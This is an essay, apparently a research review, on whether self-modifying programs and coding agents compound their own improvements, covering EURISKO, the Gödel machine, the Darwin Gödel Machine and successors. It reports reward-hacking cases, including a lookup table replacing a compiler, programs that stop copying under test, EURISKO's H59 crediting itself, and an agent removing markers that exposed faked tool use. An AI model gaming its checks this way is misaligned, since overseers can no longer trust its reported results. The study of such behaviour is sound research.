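Gaming can slow real progress because the search spends time on false improvements, and a gamed version can displace a genuine one, as in the compiler run. Checking for gaming also takes time. If a round takes ten hours and a careful review adds five, the loop completes a third fewer rounds in a month.

Another reading is that gaming mainly hides how fast real progress is. In the table's ordinary-error columns, the measured gain is twice the real gain, but the real gain still grows with more search. People can also fix the flaws that programs exploit. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that exploited errors in the physics software to move impossibly fast. After he corrected the errors, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving.

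A score can also understate progress. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying when given the test inputs, while their copying rate outside the test kept rising.

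*SpecBench* has evidence for both readings. Within a single search, the loop lost real progress when it replaced a genuine compiler with a lookup table. Across models, real progress continued but barely showed on the visible tests. Stronger models did much better than weaker ones on the hidden tests, though all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible ones.

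## What happened when early programs were set to improve their own rules?

GenProg, GEVO and the autotuners changed other programs but not their own search rules, which people had written. From the 1970s on, a few researchers built programs that could also revise their own rules.

### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat described the best-known attempt in *EURISKO* (1983). The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, to look for new ideas in fields from mathematics to chip design. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had used a fixed set of heuristics to rediscover concepts such as prime numbers, but then it ran out of discoveries. Lenat thought this happened because AM could not invent heuristics for the new topics it reached, so he built EURISKO to invent its own.

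At first Lenat let the heuristics work on one another, and the results were terrible. AM had done well by changing short pieces of code in Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to one concept often gave another sensible one. A heuristic, however, consisted of two blocks of code, an IF part and a THEN part, often more than a page long, and a small change usually broke it. Over six years, Lenat split these blocks into dozens of labeled slots, such as one for a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics.

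In one case, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, which triggered another heuristic for generalizing whatever had worked many times. EURISKO made a version of H12 with OR in place of AND in its quick test. The new version passed that test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in such tests. It tried them out, tracked their results and kept two.

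EURISKO had therefore learned something about how to improve heuristics, which changed the improver itself. Such changes were rare. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting. Only 11 of the 200 were valuable heuristics, and Lenat regretted that none was a powerful heuristic specific to that subject. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its overall search, but this always caused bugs.

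### The Traveller tournament

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of ships. Each ship had about 50 adjustable features, so there were far too many possible fleets to try every one. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as types of weapon and damage, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships.

EURISKO changed the fleet and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote several rules, each of which would have picked the winner. It checked the rules against earlier battles. If more than one rule fit those battles, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The winning rules guided its next changes to the fleet.

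EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships.

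The second win is some evidence that gains carried over from one search to the next. The new rules made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but EURISKO could still use a general heuristic it had found the first time, that the best design is usually almost extreme. It used this heuristic to quickly design a ship that played a key role in the new fleet. Lenat didn't run the search without the heuristic for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

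Lenat also did much of the selection himself. Over 1,300 hours of machine time, he stepped in about every 12 hours to delete heuristics he considered wrong and reward those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. Without him, EURISKO would have corrected some of the errors he caught, but only after wasting a great deal of time.

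One of EURISKO's own heuristics, H59, soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it, much as designers of kernel benchmarks later did with their scorers.

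### Three explanations for the stall

EURISKO eventually ran out of things to try in Traveller, and its list of tasks for the game shrank until EURISKO merged it into the list for games in general. By 1987, Lenat had run EURISKO for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields and believed it had reached its limits, although he thought its methods were probably adequate. He published no measurements of how its gains changed over time, so it isn't clear how suddenly they stopped.

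In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum blamed EURISKO's stall on a lack of common knowledge. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, and EURISKO knew very little. They compared it to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. On this view, a system makes discoveries faster the more it knows, so gains could compound, but only if it starts with enough knowledge.

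Lenat tested this idea by starting Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he predicted that Cyc would know enough to learn mostly on its own by about the end of 1994. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements over the following decades but never reached that point. This counts against Lenat's explanation, although hand-written statements may have been the wrong form of knowledge. Language models learn far more general knowledge from text, so agents built on them are a better test of the idea.

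In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO made its changes blindly or by following simple rules, so each improvement led to fewer than one other on average (k stayed below 1). Saying that k was below 1 only restates that the gains died out, so the explanation depends on the lack of insight, and nobody has measured insight in EURISKO. This explanation may also be hard to separate from Lenat's, that EURISKO lacked knowledge, since insight depends partly on knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's account plausible and thought Yudkowsky should have explained why it was wrong.

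A third explanation is that EURISKO exhausted what its representation could express. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, had already stressed the importance of how a program represents its concepts. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, added that a program must be able to build further discoveries from its new concepts. A program that starts with 100 concepts and combines them two at a time has at most 100² = 10,000 combinations to try if it can't reuse the results. Reusing them would give it more than 100 million in the next round.

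Haase's example of a dead end comes from AM. One of AM's heuristics replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so [a, b, c] and [x, y, z] both became [T, T, T]. This made lists of the same length identical, and Lenat named the resulting lists "numbers". The heuristic worked by recognizing a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing items, and it had nothing more to work on in a row of identical symbols, so AM used it only once.

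Lenat had hoped EURISKO would avoid such dead ends by revising its own heuristics. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, judged that this had apparently failed, and that EURISKO had come to depend on principles that work in many fields. He was building a successor, Cyrano, designed so that its concepts would stay usable, but it was not yet advanced enough to show whether it would keep making discoveries.

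Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that Lenat had given three different explanations for AM's slowdown over the years (too few new heuristics, the representation, and too little knowledge) without rigorously testing any of them. Dietterich suspected that AM had simply started in an area full of interesting concepts. A student, Weimin Shen, had rediscovered many of them, from addition to repeated exponentiation, by exhaustively combining a few operations. If Dietterich was right, AM's early success is little evidence of how good its heuristics were, and it was likely to slow down once it left that area.

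Other researchers couldn't check, because Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding it in a public archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death. Another user has since run it almost unchanged. Researchers may now be able to add knowledge in one run, change the representation in another, and see which run keeps producing discoveries for longer.

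### Evolving the mutations

EURISKO's heuristics could also guide mutation. In one experiment, Lenat simulated the evolution of animals. The animals hardly improved with random mutations, but they improved quickly once EURISKO had learned which traits to change together, such as thicker fur and thicker fat. Other researchers hoped that better ways to mutate could themselves evolve.

In his 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself. Normally, people write the operators that mutate and recombine programs. In Schmidhuber's proposal, these operators are also programs and evolve under higher-level operators, which can themselves evolve.

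Bruce Edmonds tried a version of this in *Meta-Genetic Programming* (1998), where two populations evolved together. One consisted of programs evolved to solve a logic problem, and the other of operators that changed those programs. An operator did well if the programs it produced were better than the ones it started from. Edmonds found that the method works only if the operators' language preserves variety among the programs. Otherwise, an operator that keeps copying the best program can look successful while giving the search nothing new to select.

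Lee Spector went further in 2001 with autoconstructive evolution, which has no separate operators for producing offspring. Each program tries to solve the problem and also contains the code that builds its own offspring. A better way of building offspring improves only the scores of a program's descendants, so a program whose own score is too low may die out before producing them.

Judging a way of making changes generally takes more work than judging a single change. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since it might require creating and testing a dozen concepts. Detecting small differences can take much more work. Suppose one operator improves a program 0.5% of the time and another 1% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 4,700 offspring from each to tell them apart reliably. In a population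 of 500, that is more than nine generations' worth of offspring per operator, and by then the programs may have changed so much that a different operator is best.

A fair comparison with fixed operators has to include this overhead, and these experiments don't establish that the self-applied versions perform better. Edmonds's logic problem is too narrow to support a general conclusion. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), Spector and colleagues acknowledged that earlier autoconstructive systems had not solved hard problems. Their new system solved a standard programming exercise, but they compared it with ordinary genetic programming using a single successful run of each and called the evidence anecdotal. It also needed human-supplied rules that forced offspring to differ from their parents.

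Simpler self-adjustment has worked better. In evolution strategies, a method from the 1960s, the search adjusts the size of its own mutations as it runs, which often helps a great deal. But this only tunes a few numbers inside a mutation operator that people designed, so the search can't discover a new kind of mutation.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, was meant to rule out harmful changes. One part of the machine works on the task while the other searches for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The rewrite can change any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

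The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows about its environment. It makes a rewrite only after proving that

expected reward from switching now > expected reward from continuing to search

The value of waiting includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a small speedup isn't enough if making it now would block a larger one. Under these conditions, every rewrite the program makes is the best choice available according to the axioms, and its long-term effects don't need a separate check.

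The guarantee is only as good as the axioms. People might be able to write them for a machine with a simple, fully specified task. For a program that repairs other software, they would have to define in advance what users want, which tests often fail to capture. Some useful rewrites also could not be proved useful, because of the limits on formal proof that Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931, so the machine has to ignore them however much they would help.

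The proof search is another obstacle. Schmidhuber suggested a method that tries all possible proof-finding programs and gives shorter ones more time. A program of n bits gets about 1/2ⁿ of the total time, so a 30-bit program that needs one second to find the proof would finish after about 2³⁰ seconds, or 34 years. At 40 bits, the length of five typed characters, the search would take almost 35,000 years. A well-chosen programming language would make useful programs shorter, and modern theorem provers search far more efficiently, but neither would supply the missing axioms.

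Many useful improvements also can't be proved to help in advance. EURISKO's preference for almost extreme designs worked in Traveller because of the game's rules and the fleets its opponents tended to bring. A Gödel machine would need axioms about both to prove beforehand that the heuristic would help, while EURISKO only had to simulate battles.

Schmidhuber had used tests before he proposed the Gödel machine. In 1997, he, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering described a learning system that could modify its own learning rules. From time to time, the system compared its rate of reward since each change with the rate before it, and undid changes that had not raised the rate. This method needs no axioms about the world, but a change can pass because the task happened to get easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests, so it can try changes that nobody could prove useful.

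## Do coding agents that rewrite their own code get better at rewriting it?

Since 2023, researchers have built self-modifying programs around language models, which start with far more knowledge than EURISKO had. In most of these systems, a frozen model, whose weights never change, does the reasoning. The agent can edit the scaffold, which is the code around the model that supplies prompts, runs tools and handles errors. These systems store versions of the agent in an archive, score them on a benchmark of programming tasks and build on the better ones.

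A better scaffold can make the next edit easier. If an agent's only editing tool overwrites whole files, the model has to rewrite the entire file to change one line, which is slow and risks new errors. If the agent gives itself a tool that replaces a single line, every later edit becomes easier, including edits to the agent itself. The benchmark scores how well the agent solves programming tasks, and rewriting an agent is only one kind of programming, so the score doesn't directly measure whether the agent gets better at rewriting itself.

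### An improver that rewrites itself

An early system of this kind came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. It starts with a short program called an improver, which gives a language model some code and a score to raise, asks for several better versions and returns the best one. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve. Write I(s) for the program that improver I makes from a starting program s, and u for the score on a task. Then

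score of I = average of u(I(s)) over a set of tasks

In each round, the current improver tries to write a new improver with a higher average.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain bits add up to an odd number, but some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. The average score on unseen puzzles rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Each round uses the improver from the previous round, so a bad rewrite also damages later rounds.

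One improver from a GPT-4 run also beat the original on five new kinds of problem. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, its programs scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original's, though on another problem the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. This is direct evidence that the new improver is better, but it may also have used more model calls. The original requested one batch of suggestions from the model, while the new one could keep requesting more until it reached its call limit. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that is better at improving other programs is not necessarily better at improving itself.

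### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It started with a deliberately simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

In each round, the system picks a parent agent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these and is one of the two best agents so far, it attempts another 140. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

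The system picks parents at random, with weights that favor high scores and few children. For an agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
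| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |

The third agent has the best score, but the second is more likely to become the next parent because the system has not yet built on it. Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task. This helped in the SWE-bench run, where two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored worse than their own parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have dropped both.

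After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20% at the start. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller.

The best agents could view a few lines of a file at a time and replace text without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one. Better editing tools could plausibly help an agent rewrite itself. Making several attempts raises the score partly by using more computation on each task.

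### What happens when the improver stays the same

To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change, even as the archive filled with better coding agents. They also tried two other ways of choosing which agents to modify.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
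| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed improver achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the gain didn't require the improver to change. It made most of its progress in the early rounds and then leveled off, which suggests that self-modification helped most later in the run.

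There is also some evidence that the changing agents were better at rewriting. Over 80 rounds, about 41 of the new agents in the full system (51%) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) when the original agent did all the rewriting. The original agent's crude editing tool may explain part of the difference, because it could only overwrite whole files and the scaffolds were getting longer.

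But the two versions ran for the same number of rounds on different budgets. The full system cost about $22,000 and gained 1.4 points per $1,000, while the fixed version cost about $10,000 and gained 1.9 points per $1,000. Some of the extra money paid for measurement, because high-scoring agents attempted more tasks. Two runs of the fixed version would have cost about as much as one run of the full system, and nobody knows how well the better of those two runs would have done. Each SWE-bench figure also comes from a single run.

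How the system chose parent agents mattered about as much as self-modification. Always building on the best agent lowered the SWE-bench score by 10 points, and keeping only the latest agent lowered it by 27. People designed the archive and the selection rule, and the agents could not change them.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the procedure that decides what to improve next, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system modified itself while working on two tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing the reward signal used to train a simulated robot. Over five runs, its median accuracy on new papers reached 71%. When the improvement procedure was held fixed, the median stayed at 0.

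They then tested skill at improvement separately by freezing each improver and giving it 50 rounds to produce an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. The median accuracy of the best agent stayed at 0 with the original improver but reached 63% with an improver from the earlier runs. The improvers from those runs had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked. They did almost as well when they started from the original task agent instead of their own. Accuracy stayed at 0 with improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the two earlier tasks.

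This is the clearest evidence so far of a system that got better at improving agents. But the starting agents scored 0 because they gave answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format accounts for an unknown part of the 63 points. Each side also ran for 50 rounds, but that doesn't mean they used equal resources, especially since earlier runs had taken 100 rounds to develop the improver.

A longer experiment tested whether the advantage would keep growing. Each system had 200 rounds on the grading task, and its improver could keep changing. Starting with a developed improver helped early on, but those systems finished at 64% and those that started from scratch finished at 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

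### Eight days of unattended improvement

In AIDE², a system that Srikanth and colleagues built at Weco AI, an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. The inner agent has a fixed dollar budget for each task. The system keeps a rewrite if it raises the average score on data that the inner agent never sees.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent tried 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. One of the changes repaired a script that had crashed the whole evaluation whenever a single test case failed, so part of the rise may come from more reliable scoring rather than a better agent.

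Weco's human-designed outer agent stayed the same throughout the run, so the seven improvements show what a fixed improver can achieve and are not evidence of compounding.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for compounding separately, in what they call an ignition test. They ran AIDE² six more times for 50 steps each, starting from the code of the inner agent from step 47. The step-47 agent did the rewriting in three runs and Weco's agent in the other three. The average final scores were almost the same, 0.780 and 0.782. On average, the step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent. Three runs on each side are too few to tell whether that difference is real, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

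The test was also demanding, because it compared the step-47 agent with an improver that people had spent two years building. A comparison with the much simpler inner agent from the start of the run would have shown more directly whether the step-47 agent had become a better improver.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by correlating each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be.

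Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent's whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the tasks that the members of the clade have passed and failed:

clade score = tasks passed / (tasks passed + tasks failed)

For example, suppose agent X passed 4 of 10 tasks, and its two children passed 12 and 14 of 20. Agent Y passed 6 of 10, and its two children passed 8 and 6 of 20. Y scored higher than X, but X's clade passed 30 of 50 tasks (60%) and Y's passed 20 of 50 (40%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would probably build on X. It draws a random number for each agent, usually close to the clade score, and picks the agent with the highest number. The draws vary more for agents with few results, so a new agent can still be picked. They vary less as the budget runs out.

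The clade score had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that its score wasn't used to predict itself. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When all agents are weighted equally, the clade score's advantage over the agent's own score on SWE-bench is much smaller, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.41 respectively.

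An agent can have a high clade score without being good at rewriting code. Its descendants may do well because they inherited good code, or because there are many of them and one got lucky. A low correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's is also partly expected, since an agent that already scores well has less room to improve.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and both ran until they had used 800 task attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less processor time than the Darwin Gödel Machine (517 hours compared with 1,231), partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

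*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this method of choosing parents but changed the evidence an agent uses to edit its code. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed task at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two tasks it attempted, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this might help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. After one failure, any of the five could be at fault, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the same fault causes a failure on a second task that uses only two of those parts, the agent can rule out the other three, and a random guess is right half the time.

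With 200 task attempts and 24 edits each, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. Running times were similar, so this is good evidence that a better improvement procedure produces larger gains in about the same time. But people designed that procedure, and the comparison doesn't show whether the final agent was better at rewriting code than the first one.

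### How quickly the gains arrived

If gains compound, later ones should be larger or take less work. AIDE² accepted its seven changes at these steps:

| Accepted change | Step | Steps since the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 | 22 |
| 4 | 39 | 11 |
| 5 | 47 | 8 |
| 6 | 63 | 16 |
| 7 | 85 | 22 |

Five of the seven came in the first half of the run. Two more runs of the same kind accepted two and four changes, for an average of 4.3. That is about what chance alone would produce. If 100 agents had unrelated random scores, the expected number of times that a new agent would beat all the earlier ones is

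1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The number of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of steady progress. The final agent's results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the gains were real.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the benchmark from the self-improvement loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each round, their system, ELITE, proposes seven improvements and makes each one in a separate copy of the current agent. Automatic checks reject copies that don't run properly. The model then reads the remaining versions, works out which changes fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. The system never tests how well any version solves programming tasks, so the scores Ren and colleagues measured afterwards did not influence the search.

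They did this in two runs of ten rounds each, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One run started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's simple scaffold and the other from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold that people had developed.

| Starting scaffold and model | Start | After the first accepted change | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| mini-swe-agent, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% |

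With the simple scaffold, the first accepted change came in round 2 and let the agent solve 13 of the 24 tasks it had been failing. The next four changes together added a net 3 of the remaining 11, and two of the four lowered the score. Having fewer failures left to fix explains only part of this slowdown, because the share fixed also fell. Six of the seven separate copies in round 2 scored between 77% and 83%, so almost any sensible change would have produced most of the gain.

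The gains in the mini-swe-agent run were more even. The first accepted change let the agent solve one more task, the next two added four, and the last three added two. The total gain was smaller, perhaps because people had already made the obvious improvements. Sixty tasks are too few to show whether the gains in either run declined slowly or stayed steady.

ELITE also took less time and money. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a run took about 5 hours and cost $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. As with the Mendel Gödel Machine, the savings came from a procedure that people had designed, and the experiments did not test whether the last agent was better than the first at making improvements.

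### Gains outside the benchmark

Rewriting an agent isn't one of the benchmark's tasks, so a change that helps only on those tasks won't help with the next rewrite. Ren and colleagues ran three systems on the same SWE-bench Pro tasks and then tested the resulting agents on two other benchmarks, with these average scores over three runs:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
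| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that used SWE-bench Pro scores to guide their search gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Overfitting to the tests may be part of the reason, but it probably isn't all of it, because ELITE never used the scores and still gained about 26 points on SWE-bench Pro and much less on the other two. The starting scaffold may have had faults that mattered mainly on SWE-bench Pro.

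The gains carried over better in some other experiments. An agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. But an agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the scores of both Claude models by little more than one point. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's fell to 13.3%.

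AIDE²'s final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. One of them, improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the tasks used to select the rewrites. However, the earlier agent from step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four, so the last two accepted changes did not improve results on every benchmark.

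The final agent also cheated less. On GPU kernel tasks, the original agent cheated in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-designed agent in 39%. By contrast, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents raised its score by removing the markers that exposed faked tool use. AIDE² may have avoided this partly because it selected agents by their results on hidden data. But each cheating rate comes from only 38 cases, and the rates include any speed-up that disappears when the kernel runs inside a larger program, which can also happen without cheating.

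### Early recursion or ordinary engineering?

Jeff Clune, an AI researcher at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues argue in the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* papers that these systems are early steps toward self-accelerating AI. Science speeds up when discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, and an agent that edits its own code can speed up in the same way. Because rewriting an agent is a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. The fixed-improver experiments and the transfer of improvement skills to math grading support this. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

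On the other reading, these systems mostly make improvements that a competent engineer would make once. The starting agents were deliberately basic, and an agent can add a missing editing tool only once. That would explain why a fixed improver achieved more than half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains, and why ELITE, which started from the same simple scaffold, got most of its gain from its first accepted change. Changing the model, which these systems can't do themselves, also had a large effect. The scaffold that scored 20% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40% with GPT-5 mini on a similar set of tasks, a gain two-thirds as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's over 80 rounds.

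Both readings can be partly right, because an improver can get better while its gains still die out. The fixed-improver runs allow a rough estimate of the reinvestment factor k. If the fixed improver's 19 points are the gain without any feedback, and the full system's 30 points are the total with it, then

30 = 19/(1 − k), so k ≈ 0.37

The same calculation for Polyglot gives k ≈ 0.42. Both estimates rest on very few runs and treat every percentage point as equally hard to gain. They also ignore the full system's higher cost, and accounting for it would lower them. More rounds might have raised them, since the full system may still have been improving when it stopped. Taken at face value, a k of about 0.4 means that feedback adds about two-thirds to the original gain and then stops producing further gains.

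Researchers could get a better estimate by giving the first and last agents the same code to improve and the same budget, and repeating the test many times. Srikanth and colleagues found it too expensive to run their ignition test more times. But at ELITE's $8 a run, 50 runs with each agent would cost about $800, plus the cost of scoring the results.

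## Why do gains shrink, and when would they not?

An estimate of k measures how quickly gains shrink, but it doesn't explain why. Three causes recur in these experiments. Extra tries become less likely to beat the best result so far, a system can run out of new versions it can reach, and smaller gains take more testing to confirm. Each cause applies only under certain conditions.

### Picking the best of many tries

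Many improvement systems produce several candidates and keep the best one. Suppose the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists how far above average the best of a sample is likely to be, and the same calculation works for larger samples.

| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
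| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

If the candidates' speeds have a standard deviation of 2%, the best of the first 10 is about 3% faster than average. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates takes 9,000 more tests and adds only about 1.2 percentage points.

If n candidates are sampled from a bell curve, the expected best is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. This limit has no ceiling, but it rises slowly as n grows. To double it, n has to rise to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

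In the table, all the candidates are changes to the same program. A loop that builds on each winner can gain much more. Ten rounds of 10 candidates would gain 15.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for 100 candidates from a single starting point. But this works only if changes to an improved program are as good, on average, as changes to the original. GEVO's results suggest that they are often worse, since it gained far less on the expert's version of ADEPT than on the first version.

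Whether gains shrink also depends on the shape of the distribution that candidates are drawn from. In a Pareto distribution, extremely high values are much more common than on a bell curve, and each tenfold increase in the number of candidates multiplies the expected value of the best one by a roughly constant factor. Some economic models treat new ideas as random draws from such a distribution, which allows growth to continue at a steady rate.

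In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) showed that steady growth doesn't require a Pareto distribution if new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ingredients make about 1,000 combinations, and 20 make about a million. If the quality of combinations follows a bell curve, the best of the thousand would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of the million about 4.9. Doubling the ingredients therefore moves the best result about 50% further above average. But testing all the combinations takes 1,000 times as much work, so an improver gets the full benefit only if it can find good combinations without testing most of them.

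### A fixed set of reachable versions

An autotuner with three on-off settings can produce only eight versions of a program. Once it has tried all eight, more searching won't help. A larger set of versions takes longer to search, but any finite set has a best version that further searching can't improve on.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents that keep revising their own work. Under their criterion, gains must shrink toward zero if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed and the score has a maximum. Gains can stay above some minimum size only if the set keeps growing.

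The proof is short. Let V₀ be the starting score, B the highest score the agent can reach, and g₁, g₂ and so on the gains in each round. The score after T rounds can't exceed B, so

g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T ≤ B − V₀

If an agent starts at 0.4 and the ceiling is 1, its gains can total at most 0.6. It can make no more than 60 gains of 0.01 or larger, and no more than 600 of 0.001 or larger. Gains of any given size must therefore stop eventually unless the ceiling rises.

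The proof allows a later gain to be larger than an earlier one. An agent could gain nothing for 200 rounds and then improve a lot, much as GEVO needed 221 generations to complete a group of four edits. Gains can still shrink if the set keeps growing, because each expansion may add less than the one before.

### Two studies of code revision

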